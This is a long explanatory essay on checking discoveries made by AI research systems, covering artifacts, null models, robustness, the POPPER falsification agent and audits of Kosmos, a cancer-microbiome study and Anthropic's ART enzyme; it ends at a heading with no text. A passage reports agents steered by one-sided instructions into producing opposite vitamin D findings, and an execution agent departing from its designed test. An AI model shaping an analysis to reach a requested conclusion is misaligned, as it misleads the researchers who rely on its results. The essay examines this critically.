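Suppose an AI research system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 870 are plain false. The other 30 are also false, but each rests on an artifact that will pass any test on data from the same source. The test detects a true effect 80% of the time, which is its power, and lets through 5% of the plain false hypotheses. These are the survivors after each round of testing:

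| Round | True | Chance | Artifact | Artifact share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test | 80 | 44 | 30 | 20% |
| Repeat on held-out data from the same source | 64 | 2 | 30 | 31% |
| Test in an independent source without the artifacts | 51 | 0 | 2 | 3% |

The held-out round removes almost every chance finding but none of the artifacts, so artifacts make up a larger share of what is left. The share of findings that are true still rises, from 52% to 67%. The independent source raises it to 97%, but if that source contained ten of the 30 artifacts, about 11 artifact findings would survive and the true share would be 82%.

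Each round also rejects a fifth of the true findings that reach it, so only 51 of the original 100 pass all three. Someone who already has an independent source could skip the held-out round, which would leave 64 true findings and about 4 false ones. Including that round removes two more false findings but also 13 true ones.

### Two laboratories and one protein

The tests are easier to compare on an invented medical study. A system analyses blood samples from 500 patients with a disease and 500 healthy people, and reports that the patients have 8% more of a certain protein. Both groups actually average 100 units, but laboratory A's machine reads 10% too high, and laboratory A handled 90% of the patients' samples and only 10% of the healthy people's. Laboratory B, whose machine is accurate, handled the rest. The measured averages are therefore 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 100 = 109 for the patients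 and 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 100 = 101 for the healthy people.

Before the system starts, the researcher could set aside 200 random samples to test the finding on later. That would catch a fluke but not the machine's error, because the patients in those 200 samples would also average about 8 units higher than the healthy people. How the researcher splits the data can matter more than how much they set aside. If they hold out all the samples from laboratory B, the finding fails, because B's 50 patients and 450 healthy people both average 100.

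A permutation test shuffles the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the 1,000 samples many times and records the difference each time. If readings have a standard deviation of 15 units, the shuffled differences will rarely exceed 3 units, so the observed difference of 8 units is far too large to be due to chance. But this shuffling also breaks the link between being a patient and going to laboratory A. Shuffling only within each laboratory keeps that link. Differences of about 8 units then appear in nearly every shuffled dataset, so the original finding is no longer unusual.

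A good null model keeps everything about the data except the claimed effect. The random phrases in the study of cognitive distortions failed to do this because they were less typical of fiction than the real ones. Biologists face the same problem when they compare a list of genes with random gene sets. A null model can preserve only what somebody recorded. If nobody wrote down which laboratory handled each tube, researchers can't shuffle within laboratories.

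For a negative control, the researcher could measure a synthetic protein that both laboratories add to every tube in the same amount. The disease can't have changed it, so if the patients' tubes read 8% higher, the difference comes from the machine. Many controls together give a rough estimate of the real false-positive rate. Of 50 proteins that the disease can't plausibly affect, two or three should show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. If 20 do, the false-positive rate on these data is nearer 40%. Finding no problem with the controls is weaker evidence than finding one, because the machine might misread only the protein of interest.

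### Many analyses of one file

Researchers can also vary the analysis, for example by adjusting for age or leaving out extreme readings. Five choices with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 versions, and an agent can run them all with little effort. A finding that appears in only a few versions may depend on an arbitrary choice.

The extra protein would appear in nearly all versions of the analysis, however the researcher handles age, sex or outliers. It would disappear only in versions that compare people whose samples went to the same laboratory. It is therefore a mistake to judge the finding by how many versions show it, because one version that adjusts for the laboratory outweighs 200 that don't.

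Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how easily an agent can steer an analysis. They gave two agents the same data from a US health survey of 2017–2018. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression and the other for evidence of no association, and both succeeded. The first agent reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points for every extra 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060.

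The results conflict less than they seem to, because the units differ. Per 10 nmol/L, the second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size.

The first agent's instructions were also better than the second's. It had to use the survey's weights, which correct for groups that the survey samples too heavily or too lightly, and to adjust for income, education, smoking and body mass as well as age and sex. The second agent was told to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent will follow biased instructions than that careful analysts would disagree. Neither analysis can show whether vitamin D affects mood, since people with depression may spend less time in the sun.

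### Going outside the dataset

Woodward (1989) distinguishes data from phenomena. The readings from the two laboratories are data, while an effect of the disease on the protein would be a phenomenon. All 243 analyses might describe the readings correctly and still be wrong about the disease.

An independent source can expose an error confined to the original data. A second hospital that sends every sample to one laboratory would find no difference between patients and healthy volunteers. But a second hospital can't expose an artifact that it shares with the first. If the protein's level falls during the day, and both hospitals take patients' blood in the morning and volunteers' in the afternoon, both will report the same false difference. Failure to repeat the finding doesn't prove that it was an artifact either, because the second hospital's patients might really differ from the first's.

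Changing the conditions tests the explanation more strictly. If the disease raises the protein, the level should fall as patients recover, but if A's machine is responsible, the reading should stay the same as long as A also handles the later samples. Eulig identified some of the wrong mechanisms in a similar way, by looking at particles further from the detector. The test can mislead if the artifact changes along with the conditions. For example, if recovered patients give blood at a clinic that uses laboratory B, their readings will fall and the protein will appear to have tracked the disease.

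Intervention means changing a supposed cause and seeing what happens. Researchers could treat a random half of the patients and check whether their protein falls. A cheaper option is to intervene on the measurement by retesting the stored samples and choosing each one's laboratory at random. The difference between the groups would then disappear, with both averaging 105. The team at Parkes did something similar when they opened the oven door. Historians can't change past events, but they can rescan the same newspaper pages with different software and see whether the trend changes.

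Interventions can also mislead. A drug that treats the disease might interfere with the chemical the machine uses to detect the protein, and a single good result may be luck. In one of Rowstron and Chadha's benchmarks, agents searched for the best material by adjusting 40 numbers. Each virtual experiment returned a noisy reading, but the final score depended on the material's true quality. When the agents could write code, GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments per attempt and Gemini 3.1 about 159. Even if every material were equally good, the highest of 35 readings would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of 159 about 2.7. Agents can avoid this bias by measuring the winning material again and using only the new reading.

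### How much agreement is worth

Checking whether a second instrument works can involve circular reasoning. Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, discusses what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenters' regress. Scientists trust data because the technique that produced them works, but they decide that the technique works because it produces the data they expect. A historian who trusts a topic model because it found familiar themes is reasoning in a similar way.

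Culp argues that scientists can break the circle with techniques that don't rely on the same theoretical assumptions. One of her examples is DNA sequencing, where different techniques use different chemical processes and often give the same sequence. If the techniques were unreliable, they would agree only if they happened to make the same errors.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of deriving or measuring it. He contrasts this with a long chain of reasoning, where errors accumulate. If each step has a 10% chance of error, a chain of ten steps is free of errors only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If three independent routes to a conclusion each have a 10% chance of failing, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. A typical run of an AI research system is mostly a chain, from loading the data to writing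 the paper. Wimsatt also wants scientists to find out where the methods stop agreeing and to explain every disagreement.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly agreement between methods supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. A method that detects 90% of real effects and reports an effect in 10% of cases where none exists has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If two such methods both report an effect, the combined ratio is 9 × 9 = 81 if their errors are independent, but only 9 if they always make the same errors. For a hypothesis that starts with a 10% chance of being true, a ratio of 9 raises the chance to 50%, and a ratio of 81 raises it to 90%.

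Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence even when they share only some of their errors. If half of each method's false positives come from a common artifact, both methods accept a false hypothesis about 5.3% of the time instead of 1%, and the ratio drops from 81 to about 15. Adding more methods with the same weakness cannot raise the ratio above 20, because the artifact makes all of them accept a false hypothesis 5% of the time.

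### The mesosome

Wimsatt warns that scientists can wrongly believe their methods are independent, and that even the best investigators may take a long time to notice. Biologists made this mistake when they believed, from about 1960 to 1983, that bacteria contained a pouch of membrane called the mesosome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, they first had to preserve the cells with chemicals, usually osmium tetroxide, because an electron microscope works in a vacuum. Some then embedded the cells in resin and sliced them, while others froze them quickly and cracked them open.

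Mesosomes appeared under various conditions. Then more and more researchers failed to find them, and experiments showed that the preserving chemicals directly damaged membranes. By the mid-1980s biologists had concluded that the preparation produced the mesosomes.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this pseudorobustness. Fitz-James, who named the mesosome, had argued that it was real using several methods of preserving cells, two kinds of microscope and a stain for living bacteria. But his evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, so a fault in that technique could affect all of it. Accounts still differ on whether mesosomes were ever isolated. Stegenga and Menon write that biochemists purified and tested them, while the encyclopedia states that nobody could isolate them.

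Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome case showed robustness had failed as a test of what is real, because biologists had spent 15 years treating images from various techniques as support for something that didn't exist. Culp (1994) disagreed in *Defending Robustness*, arguing that biologists gave up the mesosome once the evidence against it had become more robust than the evidence for it. But according to the encyclopedia, nobody has found a way to measure degrees of robustness, so we can't tell which side's evidence was more robust.

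Robert Hudson answered that the biologists trusted the microscope images until they had evidence that the process behind them was unreliable, and hadn't relied on robustness. Marcel Weber thinks they showed, as in any other causal experiment, that the chemicals made mesosomes appear. Rasmussen then attacked the practice of drawing philosophical conclusions about science from its history, and Hudson replied in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003).

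Hudson and Weber seem right that the experiments with the chemicals settled the question, since only those experiments explained where the mesosomes came from. But comparing methods was useful too, because biologists became suspicious when the methods began to give different results.

A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues had six kinds of evidence that the substance which passes traits between bacteria is DNA, including its chemical composition, its molecular weight and its response to enzymes. Critics objected that all six depended on the same purification, which could have left up to 5% protein in the sample undetected. The objection was valid, but Avery's conclusion was still correct.

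Stegenga and Menon go further and argue that methods can be physically unrelated and still not give independent evidence. They invent a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. A blond hair is evidence that the murderer is from there, because 60% of the local suspects are blond and only 40% of the others. Type A blood is also evidence, with the same percentages. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. But only 20% of the local suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the true ratio is 0.5 and the combined evidence points away from La Jolla. The multiplication fails because the two features are related among the suspects, even though the hair and the blood test share no equipment.

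They admit the example is contrived and doubt experimenters can usually verify independence in the sense the multiplication requires. Some shared assumptions are harmless, though. Two microscopes may both depend on the theory of light, which is too well established to be a concern.

Schupbach outlines an account of diverse evidence based on eliminating rival explanations, and argues that probabilistic independence doesn't capture the kind of diversity that matters here. Under this account, which is easier to apply, a new method adds something if it could rule out an explanation that the earlier methods left open. For the protein, a test at a second hospital with its own laboratory rules out the faulty machine, while a tenth analysis of the original file may rule out nothing.

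### An agent that tries to refute

Automated systems can carry out some of this work. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can't prove a hypothesis but can try to refute it. In statistical terms, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, for example that a gene does not regulate a certain protein. It works as follows:

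1. A design agent reads the hypothesis and a description of the available data tables, but not the data themselves. It proposes a test whose null hypothesis should be true if the main null hypothesis is true.
2. A language model scores how relevant the test is, and POPPER discards tests with low scores.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code for the test, which produces a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. If the product reaches 10, it accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

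An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no expected profit if the null is true. Multiplying e-values is like staking the whole payout on the next bet. If the null is true, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds £1, so the chance of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten. A threshold of 10 therefore limits false positives to 10%, and POPPER can stop testing at any point. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually get one even if the null is true.

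POPPER's formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published results fit κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p). Its average over p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, as it should be. A single test needs p = 0.0025 to reach e = 10, while two tests with p = 0.025 each can reach it together.

For the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune protein, POPPER's tests went like this:

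| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZAP70 binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its activity goes with that of the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that affect its activity also affect the pathway | no result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants in it go with related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The test without a result evidently counted as having a p-value of 1, since only that value gives the published final product of 30.78. Such a test therefore halves the evidence but doesn't end the process.

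Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of the data tables, so that any true relationship disappeared. They used a set of published findings from six fields, called DiscoveryBench, and two sets of hypotheses about genes, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model:

| False-positive rate (limit 10%) | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
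| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, assumes that they are independent and that nobody uses them to decide when to stop testing. POPPER's power was 64%, 58% and 59% on the three sets. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose to 78%. So the e-values guarantee the limit on false positives only if the agents design relevant tests and calculate the p-values correctly.

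Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a low false-positive rate doesn't mean that most accepted hypotheses are true. With 60% power and a 10% error rate, POPPER would accept 60 of the 100 true hypotheses in the opening example and 87 of the 870 plain false ones, not counting artifacts. They suggest limiting the share of false discoveries by combining the e-values of many hypotheses, but leave testing this to later work.

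### Error control with a shared artifact

POPPER's guarantee depends on the condition in the first step that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is also true. This condition fails in the case of the two laboratories. The main null hypothesis, that the disease has no effect on the protein, is true, but the test's null hypothesis, that patients and healthy people have the same average reading, is false because A's machine reads high.

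Suppose POPPER compares all patients with all healthy people, then only the women, then only people over 60, and each test gives p = 0.01, which converts to an e-value of 5. After two tests the product of the e-values is 25, and POPPER accepts the hypothesis. A third test would raise the product to 125. Each p-value is correct for its own comparison, but the tests share the same bias, so adding more only makes the wrong conclusion look stronger.

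The relevance check wouldn't help, because it measures how directly a test bears on the hypothesis, and comparing patients with healthy people bears on it very directly. The design agent's instructions correctly tell it to consider whether the test's null hypothesis would be true if the main null hypothesis were. But the agent sees only descriptions of the tables. It might notice a column for the laboratory, but it couldn't know that laboratory A's readings are too high.

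The measured error rates cover only false findings caused by chance, because shuffling the columns removes artifacts along with real effects. A harder test would leave the data intact and use hypotheses known to be false, such as those about the 50 unaffected proteins in the negative control.

POPPER's guarantee also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. Claude was probably trained on papers about the public gene databases that POPPER searched, so it may choose tests that those papers suggest will succeed. This matters less if the hypothesis is true, but it could make an artifact from a well-known database look like new confirmation.

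The agents also broke the condition in practice. Huang and colleagues used another language model to sort 128 failures, and in 17% of them POPPER had run a test that the main hypothesis didn't imply. The most common failure, at 36%, was misinterpreting a p-value. In one case, the design agent proposed a sensible test of whether the gene RAB39A affects interleukin-2, but the execution agent instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not produce interleukin-2. The p-value was tiny, and POPPER accepted a false hypothesis.

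### Agents as attackers

Fa and Culjak think systems like POPPER are a step in the right direction, but object that POPPER only reanalyses existing data. In software, a program that doesn't work fails its tests, so each attempt rules something out. An agent that analyses data has no such check, and more analysis mostly produces more plausible explanations.

Fa and Culjak propose that researchers use agents mainly to attack claims. Anyone who publishes an agent-assisted finding that no experiment has confirmed would include the best attempts to refute it. The agent would look for rival explanations, such as selection or measurement error, and run the checks most likely to expose them. Journals would require a package that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack the main claim. Fa and Culjak note that serious attempts at refutation used to take too much time for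 most researchers. If an agent can produce analyses with almost no effort, it can produce refutations just as easily, so researchers have less excuse for leaving them out.

The argument about resources is convincing for reanalysis, but even a test that takes few resources can do harm by rejecting true findings. A true finding that each test detects 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of passing five tests in a row. Suppose reviewers retested each of the 80 true findings and 30 artifacts that passed the first test in the opening example five times, using fresh data from the same source, and rejected any that failed once. They would keep about 26 true findings and all 30 artifacts. Adding up the evidence across tests, as POPPER does, is better than rejecting a finding after one failure, but it wouldn't remove the artifacts either.

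An attacker can also be biased. The agent that found no link between vitamin D and depression used a cruder analysis than its opponent did. Someone who saw only that agent's report might think it had refuted a careful study. People therefore have to spend time judging whether each attack is fair.

New measurements take even more resources, and Fa and Culjak's standard ultimately requires them. They want agents to design experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations, and they would treat a claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. That is sensible for a claim about vitamin D, which researchers can test in a randomised trial, but too strict for history, where nobody can run the experiment and an independent archive may be the best evidence available.

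In the longer run, Fa and Culjak expect agents to run the experiments themselves in automated laboratories. That would make interventions cheaper, but the laboratories will introduce their own artifacts. For instance, samples near the edge of a plate can dry out faster than in the middle. If a robot always puts the treated samples at the edge, repeating the experiment hundreds of times overnight will repeat the error each time. Assigning positions at random would prevent this error.

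A useful objection specifies an artifact and what else should be true if that artifact caused the pattern. For example, if patients and healthy people differ only because laboratory A reads high, then patients and healthy people whose samples both went to A should have the same average, which anyone with the data can check. "The result may be due to confounding" is too vague to test, and an agent can write it about any paper.

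## What happened when researchers re-tested AI-generated discoveries?

Outsiders have rarely gone back to a particular finding from an AI research system and tried to refute it. One early attempt concerned Kosmos, a system from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal. It works for up to twelve hours, running about 42,000 lines of code and reading about 1,500 papers before it writes its reports. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, took three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about radiation and cancer, rebuilt the analyses, and asked whether genes picked at random would have done as well:

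| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of p53 | 4 cell lines | correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns certain genes down | 16 breast cancer cell lines | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns certain genes up | 16 breast cancer cell lines | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
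| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
| The same twelve genes | 248 patients | hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

OGT and CDO1 belong to one hypothesis, so Nusrat and Nusrat count one success (CDO1), one ambiguous result (the twelve genes) and one failure (p53).

### One gene out of 10,000

The protein p53 coordinates a cell's response to damaged DNA. Kosmos had predicted that cells with more active damage-response genes before irradiation would show a stronger p53 response afterwards. In the four cell lines, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction.

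Four cell lines were too few to support this hypothesis or to provide much evidence against it. Kosmos should not have presented it as a discovery, and Nusrat and Nusrat go too far in calling it refuted. There are only 24 ways to rank four cell lines, and two of them give a perfect correlation, positive or negative. Chance alone would therefore produce a perfect correlation 8% of the time, so no ranking could have passed the usual 5% threshold.

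CDO1 passed the test that OGT failed. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes had a correlation as strong. That is impressive if Kosmos chose CDO1 because of what biologists already knew about it. But if Kosmos searched all the genes in the same 16 cell lines and reported one of the best, a correlation this strong would be expected, because about 78 genes in a set of 20,000 would do as well. Nusrat and Nusrat think the literature may have guided Kosmos to CDO1. They reused the datasets Kosmos had analysed instead of testing CDO1 on new cells, and they acknowledge that independent data would be better.

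The twelve-gene signature is the hardest to judge. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher score relapses first, and random guessing gives 0.5. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk of relapse rises with each unit of the score. A standard test of the hazard ratio gave p = 0.007, which many readers would accept. But more than a third of random signatures had an effect at least as large.

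Concordance is probably the fairer of the two measures. Nusrat and Nusrat scored each patient by the plain average of the twelve genes. If one signature's scores vary half as much between patients as another's, its hazard ratio per unit must be larger to describe the same difference in risk. Concordance depends only on how the scores rank the patients. On concordance, the signature did better than all but 1.7% of the random signatures. As with CDO1, though, Kosmos may have picked the genes using data from these same patients.

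### A signature of laughter that predicts cancer deaths

Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the twelve genes mostly reflect how fast the tumour's cells divide. The suspicion dates back to *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011). Cancer researchers often find a group of genes linked to some mechanism in mice or cell cultures, show that the group's activity predicts how long patients survive, and conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer. Venet and colleagues ran the same survival test on groups of genes unconnected to cancer. One came from a study of how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, another came from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and a third marked where on the body a skin cell came from. All three predicted survival among 295 Dutch breast cancer patients.

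They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the signatures did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes significantly predicted survival. Even a single gene had a 26% chance of passing the 5% significance threshold.

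Cell division explains this. Fast-growing tumours tend to lead to worse outcomes, and in these patients the activity of 58% of all measured genes was correlated with cell division. A random set of genes therefore contains many that are weakly correlated with division, and combining them strengthens the signal. If each gene has a correlation of 0.2 with the speed of division and otherwise varies independently, the average of 12 genes has a correlation of 0.58 with it, and the average of 100 has a correlation of 0.90.

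To test this explanation, Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from healthy tissue, using the 1% of genes that most closely followed PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells. When they adjusted the tumour data for the index, the signatures lost nearly all their power to predict survival. When they shuffled the index among patients before adjusting, the signatures kept their power, so the loss was not caused by the adjustment damaging the data. Removing known cell-division genes from a signature did not solve the problem, because many other genes also follow division.

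Cell division is part of the disease, so this is confounding by real biology, not strictly a data artifact. A doctor who only wants to know which patients are at risk can use a signature that tracks cell division. The signature misleads when somebody presents it as evidence for a different mechanism, such as stem cells.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* defends one such signature. It objects that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects, with hazard ratios of 1.8 to 2.4, and that Venet and colleagues tried them on only one group of patients. It argues that a random signature that does well in one group will fail in others. That holds for signatures that succeed by chance, but a random set of genes that tracks cell division can succeed repeatedly, because fast-growing tumours occur in every group of patients. Venet and colleagues did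 repeat their comparison of published and random signatures in a second group, where only about 30% of the 47 published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones.

In *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, researchers showed how testing in several groups of patients can help rule out chance findings. They generated more than 5 million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 predicted outcomes in three separate groups of patients, but none did so in a fourth. Each random signature started from 225 random genes and went through the same selection steps as the real one. This makes the comparison fairer, because selecting from the data improves the random signatures too. By contrast, the audit of Kosmos compared genes that Kosmos may have selected with genes that nobody had selected.

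### What Kosmos's makers measured

Kosmos's makers had already published an accuracy figure, and it looks much better than one success in three. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports. They asked scientists to check each one by doing their own analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements. The published percentages and the total imply these counts:

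| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The hypotheses in the radiation audit are most similar to the interpretations, where Kosmos did worst. The two results are consistent because both samples are tiny. Eleven out of 19 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 80%, and one out of three with a rate from 1% to 91%.

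A discovery also depends on several statements all being true. If it relies on three data analyses and one interpretation, all four are correct only 36% of the time (0.855³ × 0.579), given the error rates in the table and assuming that errors are independent.

A second analysis of the same file would reproduce any artifacts in it, so even the 85.5% is not a rate of artifact-free findings. One of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present concerns mice whose brains were better protected from injury when cooled. Kosmos and the original team used the same measurements from the same few mice, and their estimates for the 15 leading chemicals matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The match is good evidence that Kosmos analysed the file correctly, but it doesn't show whether other mice would have the same changes.

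Kosmos went further than the original team on one point, trying to rule out that the cooled brains were making new nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of recycling old ones. Mitchener and colleagues concede that the data can't rule this out, because they measure how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the brain was making it.

### Microbes that seemed to identify every cancer

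The best-documented case of data processing creating an apparent discovery predates today's AI research systems. People designed the study, and a machine-learning program found the pattern. In March 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in Nature that different types of tumour carry different microbes. They had searched for microbial DNA and RNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequences from more than 10,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. Their program could tell many of the cancers apart with near-perfect accuracy, which raised hopes of diagnosing cancer from microbial traces in blood.

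In a 2023 paper in mBio, Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues re-analysed the data and found two independent faults. One was that human DNA had inflated the bacterial counts, and most of the fragments labelled as bacteria were human. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, which software had compared with a database of microbial genomes. Some of those genomes were contaminated with human sequences, and the database had no human genome to which the software could assign the human fragments instead.

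The other fault was in the normalisation, the step meant to make samples comparable, and it wrote the type of cancer into the data. A simplified example shows how this can happen:

1. The software converts each count to a logarithm, using log₂[(count + 0.5) / (total + 1) × 1,000,000], where the total is the number of microbial fragments in the sample. The 0.5 is there because zero has no logarithm.
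2. A microbe that is completely absent therefore gets a value that depends on the total. In a sample with 100,000 fragments the value is 2.3, and in a sample with 400,000 it is 0.3.
3. The software then shifts the values to correct for technical differences, such as which centre sequenced the sample. Suppose it lowers all values from centre A by 1 and raises all values from centre B by 1.
4. The centres did not handle the same mix of cancers. If A handled most of the adrenal tumours and B most of the lung tumours, the absent microbe now has one typical value in adrenal tumours and another in lung tumours.
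5. The learning program receives only the final values. It learns that this microbe separates the two cancers, although every original count was zero.

Gihawi and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. One of the strongest markers of a rare adrenal cancer was a genus of viruses that infect shrimp. Hardly any samples contained even one fragment from it, but normalisation gave the adrenal tumours distinct values.

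Poore and colleagues normalised all the samples before setting some aside to test the program. The held-out tumours therefore carried the same tags as the training tumours, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. More than a dozen later studies used the same data, so their agreement with the original added no independent support.

Nature retracted the paper in June 2024. Poore and colleagues defended their conclusions in a new analysis that year, arguing that microbial differences between cancers remain under different methods. Even if those differences are real, the 2020 classifier could have achieved its accuracy without any microbes.

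Anyone who compared the raw counts with the normalised table could see the mistake. An agent that downloads only the normalised table would find no zeros, only decimal numbers that separate the cancers very well.

### 341 papers from one health survey

Sometimes a problem appears only when someone reads hundreds of papers together, because no single paper looks wrong. In a 2025 PLOS Biology study, Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues examined papers this way that were based on NHANES, the US survey that also supplied the vitamin D and depression data Fa and Culjak gave to their two agents. NHANES combines interviews, physical examinations and blood tests, and anyone can download the results in a machine-readable format.

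Suchak and colleagues searched for papers with a simple design that tests whether one factor, such as a blood measurement, is associated with one health condition. They found 341. About four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

With 300 factors and 100 conditions, this design allows 30,000 pairs, and about 1,500 would be significant at the 5% level even if no factor had anything to do with any condition. If researchers publish only the significant pairs, the literature fills with chance results, even if each author ran only one test. Many of the papers also used only some of the survey's years or age groups without explaining why, which gives a researcher more chances to find a significant result.

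Suchak and colleagues examined 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression, to see how many of the links might be due to chance. Only 13 of the associations were still significant after a correction for multiple testing. The other 15 may still be real, because a correction also removes weak but real associations. The 13 factors may not cause depression, because each person took the survey only once and the data can't show whether the factor or the depression came first.

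The evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial. The surge coincided with the spread of language models, which are good at writing the same kind of paper about a new pair of variables. Companies that sell ready-made papers could also have produced the surge, with or without AI. ChatGPT can't explain the beginning of the rise, because the count had already jumped in 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. Nobody has shown how many of the 341 papers a language model helped to analyse or write.

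### Repeats beside a known enzyme

The AI company Anthropic sent a more recent discovery to a laboratory before announcing it. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, reported that agents running the company's Claude models had found an unusual arrangement of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents spent 21 hours examining reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. From a collection of more than 200,000, the agents chose 3,500 systems for a closer look and wrote reports on 20.

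ART, the system Anthropic singled out, combines a known reverse transcriptase with a neighbouring gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters. The row resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, such a row stores the sequences that guide the enzyme to its target.

A row of repeats in a database could be an artifact, because the software that assembles long sequences from short fragments can easily miscount or misplace repeated stretches. In a laboratory check, human scientists found that when a virus carrying the row infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the cells contained many copies of it as separate short RNA molecules. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, take this as a sign that a varied set of RNAs directs the enzyme.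 The experiment makes an assembly error an unlikely explanation for the whole row and shows that the row is active during infection. It doesn't show what the RNAs do, and Anthropic says the function is still unknown.

Outside biologists mostly accepted the pattern but questioned its importance. Recul reports that Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results are preliminary and don't demonstrate gene editing. In a widely shared post quoted by the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, a biologist wrote that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part.

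There is also a dispute over who saw the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did, but he suspects that the search relied on more earlier knowledge and human direction than the term "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

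Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that the agent didn't simply recall the pattern. The session records show it examining the DNA directly and picking out the repeats, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence doesn't establish why the agents considered this enzyme worth examining.

The dispute affects who gets credit for finding the repeats more than whether they exist. If Mestre is right, a person and a set of agents both found them, which is some further reason to think they are real. The evidence would be stronger if the two had used different sequence data and nothing from his work had reached the agents.

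### Data that nobody measured

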